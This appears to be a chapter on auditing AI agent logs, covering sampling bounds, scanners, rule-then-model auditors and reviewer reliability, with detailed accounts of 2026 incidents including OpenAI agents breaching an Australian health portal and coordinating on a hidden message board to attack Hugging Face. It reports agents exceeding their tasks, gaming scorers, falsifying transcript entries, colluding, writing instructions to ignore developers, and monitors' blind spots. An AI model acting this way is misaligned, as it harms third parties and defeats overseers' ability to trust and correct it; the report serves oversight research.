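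In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints from an apparent authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. Seven analyses of the model's internals, including patching, did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. These methods may have missed one, or the effect may be spread over much of the network.

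The shop probably can't use patching, because a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't receive its activations. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They run the log through small open models and calculate which passages most affect how strongly those models favour the recorded action over an alternative. The complete system found the labelled source of an action 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model. Liu and colleagues say this identifies an action's basis in the visible log, not its causes inside the model that acted.

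### A chip with nothing hidden

Suppose an operator could store every activation and run any test on the model. Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a comparable situation with a much simpler machine. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and video games. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the two could check whether the methods led to the right answers.

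Hobbyists had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built an exact simulation. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, roughly as much as the activations for 1,100 tokens in the example above. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a "behaviour".

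A good explanation of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes its registers (small stores for numbers) or uses its arithmetic unit to calculate something. The analyses revealed many patterns, but nothing close to that explanation.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
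| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game. They perform simple functions such as addition |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly "tuned" to brightness | The transistors examined had no direct role in brightness |
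| Comparing the activity of transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across large groups | The interactions are simple, though the statistics resemble those of brains |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one area's activity from another's past activity | Some correct links, such as registers affecting the accumulator, where results are stored | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the analysis missed for Pitfall |
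| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

The removal test is the most instructive for an audit because it was a proper intervention on a perfect copy of the chip. Its results were correct, but they were easy to misinterpret. A transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was necessary for starting that game, which doesn't show that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

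Jonas and Kording list several limits of their own study. The chip ran only the start of three games, so many of its functions were never active. Programs that repeat a single operation might have given clearer results. They used standard methods, and newer ones might do better. They still consider the wiring diagram useful, since nobody could have simulated the chip without it.

### What replies and later research add

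Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains are variable and highly redundant, change as they learn, and don't separate software from hardware, so methods for studying brains won't necessarily work on chips. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful researchers already believed. Fakhar and Hilgetag responded to the removal test, and their results suggest that removing combinations of parts would have been more informative.

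Researchers also disagree about what was missing. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), passive recordings aren't enough to work out how neurons respond to their inputs, even with a complete wiring diagram, so experimenters have to stimulate neurons and observe the effects. The chip study shows that interventions aren't always enough either. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that researchers lacked a theory of which structures perform which functions. Jonas similarly called in Science News for testable theories to guide data collection.

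Researchers can record and change everything inside a language model, as they can with the chip. But nobody designed the model's internal functions, so, as with the brain, there is no blueprint against which to check an explanation. Language models are also far larger than the chip. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million for each transistor in the 6502. The tools for studying all three are similar. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists probes, patching and visualisation as the standard tools for interpreting neural networks, and compares the field's early work with decades of research on vision in animals.

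Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have helped explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. But *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simple research models were failing on real ones, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. An auditor should therefore be wary of a log that contains only one team's feature labels.

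In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, more optimistically, that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that researchers can assess how well a proposed explanation fits the model. A proposed explanation has to make predictions that can fail. For example, if the explanation is that the model pays because it represents the refund as "approved", then weakening that representation should make payments rarer in new cases too, and by more than weakening a random direction does.

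An auditor often doesn't need a full explanation of how the model works. The shop can find out whether m7 affects its payments by re-running the agent, without knowing how the model represents approval. Patching becomes useful when editing the text can't separate two explanations, such as whether the model relies on the sum in m7 or on the word "approved".

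## Reading logs when there are too many to read

Investigators have to find a suspicious run before they can study it with re-runs or activation patching. Suppose the shop's agent handled 100,000 refund requests in October. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need about 16,700 hours to read them all, or roughly ten years of full-time work. The shop has to read a sample, search for signs of trouble, or leave most of the reading to a model.

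| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost for October |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | Problems of any kind, including unexpected ones, and how common they are | Most rare problems | 50 hours for 300 runs |
| Software searches for keywords or patterns | Every run that matches | The same behaviour in other words or through another tool | Almost nothing, plus the time to read the matches |
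| A model summarises or flags runs | Behaviour that is easier to describe than to match | Runs it misjudges | About 5 billion tokens if it examines every action |
| People check the model's flags | False alarms | Bad runs the model didn't flag | Ten minutes per flag |

### How much a random sample can rule out

If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance that n random runs include no bad one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

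(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the shop reads 300 random runs and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of October's runs were bad. That still allows for up to 1,000 bad refunds. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 runs and find nothing wrong, which would take 5,000 hours.

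The bound also assumes that readers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only a share r, the bound rises to 3/(r × n), so readers who miss half the bad runs in a sample of 300 can rule out only a rate above 2%. The sample also has to be drawn at random from all the runs. The latest 300 aren't a random sample of October's runs, and runs that were never logged can't be sampled at all.

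The shop may want to read a larger share of the expensive refunds, where mistakes cost most. It can still estimate the overall rate of mistakes if it samples at random within each price group and weights each group's rate by the number of refunds in that group.

### What a targeted search leaves unknown

Suppose the shop searches for refunds above 200 euros where the prompt contained a memory labelled "unendorsed". It gets 2,000 matches, reads them all, and finds 40 bad refunds. If those were the only bad ones in October, a random sample of 300 runs would most likely have contained none of them. The search is far better for finding cases to repair.

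The matches are much less useful for estimating how common bad refunds are. The 2% rate applies only to the matches, and 40 bad refunds is a minimum for the month. To get a maximum, the shop has to sample the other 98,000 runs. If it checks 300 of those and finds no bad refunds, up to about 980 more could remain, for a total between 40 and about 1,020.

Published incidents also come from a search. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. According to Mediafax's Romanian-language report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the company warned against using the six reports to measure how often this happens.

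A search can also use a signal that is only loosely connected to the problem. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the conversations with worsening mood would. Searching those first would help, but a reviewer would still have to read about 50 conversations to find each violation, instead of 100.

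### From a question to a measured rate

The guide by Dubois and colleagues brings together the practices of several groups that test AI systems. NIST, which contributed to it, describes a process of preparing the log data, then designing and validating a scanner in a loop. A scanner is a program that checks transcripts for one kind of event by matching patterns or asking a model.

The guide's examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists Inspect, LangSmith and Claude Code among the tool's transcript sources, and explains that users can compare a scanner's results with human labels. Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, can also import Inspect's logs, so a team can examine the same runs in both tools.

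For the shop, a sound review could go like this:

1. State a question that the log can answer. "Did the agent pay because of an unendorsed claim?" asks for a cause, which reading can't settle. "Did the agent pay more than 200 euros when the only support for the amount was unendorsed?" is better. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which used logs to expose misleading test scores, adds that the purpose of the review determines how much proof it needs.

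2. Check that the log contains the necessary fields. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logging that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Without source labels, no reader can answer the shop's question, however long the transcripts are.

3. Write a codebook, the rules for deciding whether a run counts. The reviewers start by reading some transcripts with the general question in mind and then narrow it to specific conditions. Does a partial refund count? What if the customer's file supports half of the amount? Two people should then label the same runs separately, because their disagreements show where the rules are unclear.

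4. Label a test set and keep it apart from the runs used to write the codebook. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for such a set as an open question, but arithmetic gives a rough guide. If a scanner catches 80% of bad runs, a test on 50 bad runs measures that to within about 11 percentage points, and a test on 200 to within about 6. A random sample rarely contains that many, so the shop will have to add bad runs from searches, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

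5. Measure both error rates, the share of bad runs that the scanner misses and the share of good runs that it flags. Then read the mistakes, improve the scanner and repeat. The final measurement needs runs that played no part in the improvements.

6. Run the scanner on everything, keeping its version and full answers. People check the flags and a random sample of the runs without one.

The share of flagged runs isn't yet the share of bad runs. If the error rates from step 5 hold for October's runs, the shop can correct for them:

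true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For example, suppose a scanner with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 3% of October's runs. The estimated share of bad runs is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 3%, the estimate drops to zero. A test on 1,000 good runs measures a 2% false-alarm rate only to within about 0.9 percentage points, so when bad runs are rare, having people check the flagged runs is safer than relying on the formula.

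Comparisons between two groups of runs can be more reliable. Mediafax reports that OpenAI looked for compaction summaries in which a model told itself to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. It detected this in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure includes any false alarms, so if the false-alarm rate was the same for both models, it was at most about 0.27%, and at least about 1.9% of Sol's summaries were real cases.

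### Cheap rules first, then a model

A model that examines every action uses a lot of tokens. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) first applies rules that need little compute, then uses a model. Some rules match a single event, such as a certain kind of shell command. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and a message later leaving the system.

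When a rule matches, an auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the task, the agent's recent records and a description of the rule. The model labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records behind its verdict. One "malicious" or three "suspicious" verdicts flag the run. The system is meant to stop actions before they happen, but the main test replayed recorded runs, so the results are also relevant to reviewing logs afterwards.

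The same model also wrote the rules. It began with one broad rule that covered every action able to change something or send information out, and revised the rules and the auditing prompt over five rounds. Each revision had to raise the score

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start).

The researchers then tested the result on 149 new runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

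| Setup | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Initial rule, then model | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules, then model | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules saved 69% of the tokens and missed ten harmful runs that the full check had caught. In five of these, no rule matched the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which were logged by element number instead of the button's text, so the rules could not detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

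Whether the saving is worth the misses depends on the price. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, checking every action in October's 100,000 runs would cost the shop about $9,600, while using the revised rules would cost about $2,900. A shop that loses 900 euros on a bad refund might well pay the extra $6,700 to miss fewer of them.

Checking false alarms may cost much more than tokens. The revised system wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless runs used to improve it, 24.2% of the 33 set aside for validation, and 5.9% of the 68 in the final test. The last two sets, which were not used to improve the system, had 12 false alarms in 101 runs, or about 12%. If the shop had the same rate, people would have to read about 12,000 harmless runs, which would take 2,000 hours.

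The formula for J doesn't reflect this, because it gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. That is reasonable when half the runs are harmful. If only 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, one more point of detection finds one more harmful run, while one more point of false alarms flags 999 more harmless runs. An operator should set the weights according to its own traffic.

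The reported detection rates may be higher than the method would achieve in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and a model judge agreed, and left out runs where the agent had tried something unsafe but failed. These exclusions removed many of the hard cases. Anthropic's safeguards also refused some auditing requests, mostly about malicious runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. In two simulated systems of several agents, the method flagged every attack and cut token use by more than 80%, but each system had only one attack scenario.

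### How reliable the readers are

People are a weaker check than the procedure above might suggest. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full records of research projects barely beat chance at telling sabotaged from honest work (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). The best models did somewhat better, at 0.73 to 0.74, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

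A model that reads logs may also be checking something other than conduct. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. An automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. It was grading the research task, so a "correct" mark is no evidence that it rated the model's method of getting the data as acceptable. An operator that wants to know about conduct needs a scanner that checks how the model behaved.

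Grading errors can have lasting effects if the grades are used in training. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. Graders also need monitoring. On 6 October 2026, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

Transcripts can also contain instructions that affect the model reviewing them. In 27 of the summaries that OpenAI examined, a model from the Astra family had written jailbreak-like instructions, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. The shop can test for this by adding such instructions to some transcripts in its labelled set and checking whether the reviewing model's verdicts change.

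Researchers don't know how quickly a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer, or how its accuracy changes when it looks for several behaviours at once. Dubois and colleagues write that much of the current advice comes from informal experiments. Until there are better studies, the labelled set should include long runs as well as short ones.

Flags are easier to check when the scanner quotes the lines behind them. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotation is in the log, and a person can start with those lines instead of reading the transcript from the beginning. This makes false alarms quicker to dismiss, but it doesn't help find runs that the scanner missed.

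### An hour and twelve weeks

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of them acted against real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project.

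Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, who found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world, partly because a maintainer of the software project read the malicious code and rejected it.

The hour is counted from the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed. General network monitoring raised the alarm, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Occasional spot checks would have been a poor substitute, because a reader who picked 10 of the 122 runs at random would have had a 41% chance of missing all ten bad runs and a 92% chance of missing any particular one.

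The other incident took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
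|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

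TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days to the notification because the breach happened on 18 June in US time.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The evidence had been in its records since June, but nobody recognised it for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Still, Services Australia could have started fixing the vulnerability nearly three months earlier if someone at OpenAI had read the run on the day it happened and reported it.

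The agency's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

AISI had the easier task, with only 122 runs to review and an unusual network connection to alert it. OpenAI had billions of runs, and an agent looking up statistics on a government website doesn't obviously stand out. Still, a larger volume is a reason to automate the first reading rather than postpone it.

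Other incidents also went unnoticed for days or months, as dates from Forlini and Mediafax show.

| Incident at OpenAI | Date | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model used access keys exposed in public code | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| A model paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't provided | 26 June | September | At least 67 days |
| A model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |

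Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and it discovered or disclosed them months later. These delays probably understate the problem, because they don't include incidents that nobody has found yet.

Both organisations have since moved towards reading logs as the agents work. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. In a statement that Forlini quotes, OpenAI says it now monitors all evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic for misalignment. According to CyberScoop, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved.

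Someone still has to act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warning signs before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

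## What investigators could establish from the logs of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on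 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged activity in the company's own systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Each company had records of only part of the attack, and the two identified the attacker by comparing their records.

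### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They ended up with two records, which different software had produced:

- **The message board.** OpenAI copied it on 20 July. It contained 1.2 million entries with the prefix that agents used for messages, mostly fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to over 70,000 messages and files.
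- **The transcripts.** There were about 1,300 of them, all with raw reasoning text, and many ran to millions of tokens.

For the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to its transcripts. That is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 48% because the sample was so small. OpenAI repeated the check with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of those to METR's transcripts and, allowing for missed matches, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%. METR had therefore not seen the runs that produced about 70% of the attack messages.

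OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. The set included ExploitGym runs by either model from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the board's address followed by the message prefix. This set and the earlier one overlapped, and together they made up the final 1,300.

Before METR received the larger set, it was very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and it didn't know whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. The larger set covered nearly all the agents that wrote on the board, so METR could trace messages to particular runs and confirm that a name usually referred to the same agent.

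### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

METR repeated the check on the final set. It drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files, and had a model search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the run and the action | 93 |
| Found the run but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Runs in the set had written 99 of the 100 sampled messages, so METR concludes that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts showed only 93 of the messages being written, so METR estimates that they record a bit over 90% of the activity. The 95% ranges are about 95% to almost 100% for the share these agents produced and 86% to 97% for the share the transcripts record.

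This is a good check because an agent's message should appear in both records, just as a refund should appear in both the shop's log and the bank's. But it counts only messages, so it would miss an agent that read the board without posting before attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own records could help, which show about 17,600 automated actions according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

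The sample also came from the board, so it couldn't include messages deleted before 20 July. This matters because agents had gained administrator access to the package store by then. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt, and it considers significant changes unlikely.

Checking the messages in the transcripts against the board could reveal deleted ones. METR built a database of messages that agents had written or read in the transcripts, though for a different purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board. METR attributes the excess mostly to failed posts and partly to duplicates, so the difference isn't evidence that messages were deleted, but it doesn't rule deletion out.

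### Gaps in the record

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a clock command. If entries a and b have known times t_a and t_b, an entry i between them gets

t_i = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (i − a) / (b − a).

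Suppose an agent checks the clock at 14:00 in entry 100 and at 14:20 in entry 200. The formula then puts entry 150 at 14:10. It assumes that all entries take equally long, so the estimate will be wrong if entry 101 started a program that ran for 15 minutes.

To test the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were within seconds for the ten actions with a clock reading and within a few minutes for the ten that fell between clock readings.

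The two reports also give similar times for the main steps of the attack. METR places the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first extraction of server data at about 04:40 on 11 July and the first execution of code at about 16:00 that day. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. However, METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI mentions 14. When two agents posted the same idea at about the same time, errors of a few minutes also make it hard to tell which had it first.

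Other activity is missing altogether because the agents worked in containers that sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript, but not the messages the agent had posted. One agent came across its own messages and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

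Some transcripts also end too early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process stopped the agents but doesn't know, and it can't say whether they would have achieved their goals.

Agents also communicated in other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the store. METR found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Its searches of the transcripts suggest that only a small minority of relevant communication took place elsewhere.

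Finally, over 7% of the transcripts contained some entries that agents had falsified, and all the cases METR found were small tests.

### Delegating the reading to a model

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model searched all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated the examples it found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

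METR calls these analysing agents often unreliable and describes several errors:

- One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception didn't pick up the falsified entries, which a later, more specific search found.
- One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem.

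METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but isn't confident that it would have detected any. A different model should have read at least a sample of the transcripts, since it might not share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots.

Some figures also depended heavily on the search instructions. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while a search with looser criteria found about 50%.

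### What happened

The sequence of events is the best-supported finding because the board, the transcripts and the two companies' records largely agree on it. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so many worked together on ways to fool it. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board switched to the attack.

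The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked more than the flag. In OpenAI's version, it checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Their transcripts contain many discussions of the nonexistent check, and an investigator who had only those transcripts could easily have concluded that it was real.

### What the agents wrote as reasons

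Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI faced demands for more information, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The reasoning text partly explains this. METR used a model to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
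| A solution to the task, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On this basis, METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and it disputes the common account that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. The table alone is weak support for this, since 97 and 89 are nearly the same. When the model had to choose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or earlier runs for roughly 30%. METR says that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The stronger argument for its conclusion is that the agents already had a way to produce the flags.

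Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, so it can't say how common the awareness was. A search of the full set of transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

These texts are unusually frank, so they are good evidence that agents recognised the problem. They are poorer evidence of why the agents acted, because reasoning text tends to leave out simple influences. For example, an agent may join an attack because hundreds of others have joined, but not write that down. Counting the 21 agents that mentioned helping others is therefore not a reliable way to measure how many were influenced by other agents.

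### What caused the behaviour

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't test explanations by re-running the main model under changed conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

OpenAI investigated the causes itself. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four contributing patterns: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

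The evidence on impossible tasks is striking. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This still doesn't show that agents went to the board because their tasks were impossible. Agents with unsolved tasks may simply have worked longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. Separating the two explanations would require giving agents the same amount of reasoning on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

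OpenAI also reviewed training records, which METR didn't have, and found that agents had already used the package store as a message board in May, while the research model was in training. Agents in the July transcripts nevertheless wrote as if they had just discovered that they could communicate. OpenAI believes the habit developed from training with an approved collaboration tool, and that rewards then reinforced it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent during one training run, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require training a similar model without those rewards.

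In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the software and instructions from a public product. This is good evidence that the setup matters, but weaker evidence about the July agents, because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model it tested.

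The two reports also seem to conflict about the falsified entries. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither organization explains whether they do. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't ask about this.

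### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The logs could also have helped before the attack. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and activity on a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

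OpenAI had software that monitors reasoning text for misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI also says it used findings from the investigation to make the software better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the software may do worse on a new incident.

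### The terms of access

Before the investigation, METR had listed what outsiders would need to find the root causes of such an incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what METR received.

| What METR had called for | What METR received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly all relevant runs from 7 to 13 July, and one earlier transcript |
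| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to request what they needed.

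OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Readers can't check those paraphrases against the original wording.

METR took no payment apart from the free credits. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

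Outsiders who accept such terms can still obtain better evidence. METR measured what was missing from the first set of transcripts and wrote this into its draft, and OpenAI then provided a much more complete set. A critic could argue that outsiders should nevertheless refuse, because their names lend credibility to an investigation whose limits the company has chosen. This objection is stronger for the causes, because METR had no comparable way to check OpenAI's explanation of them.

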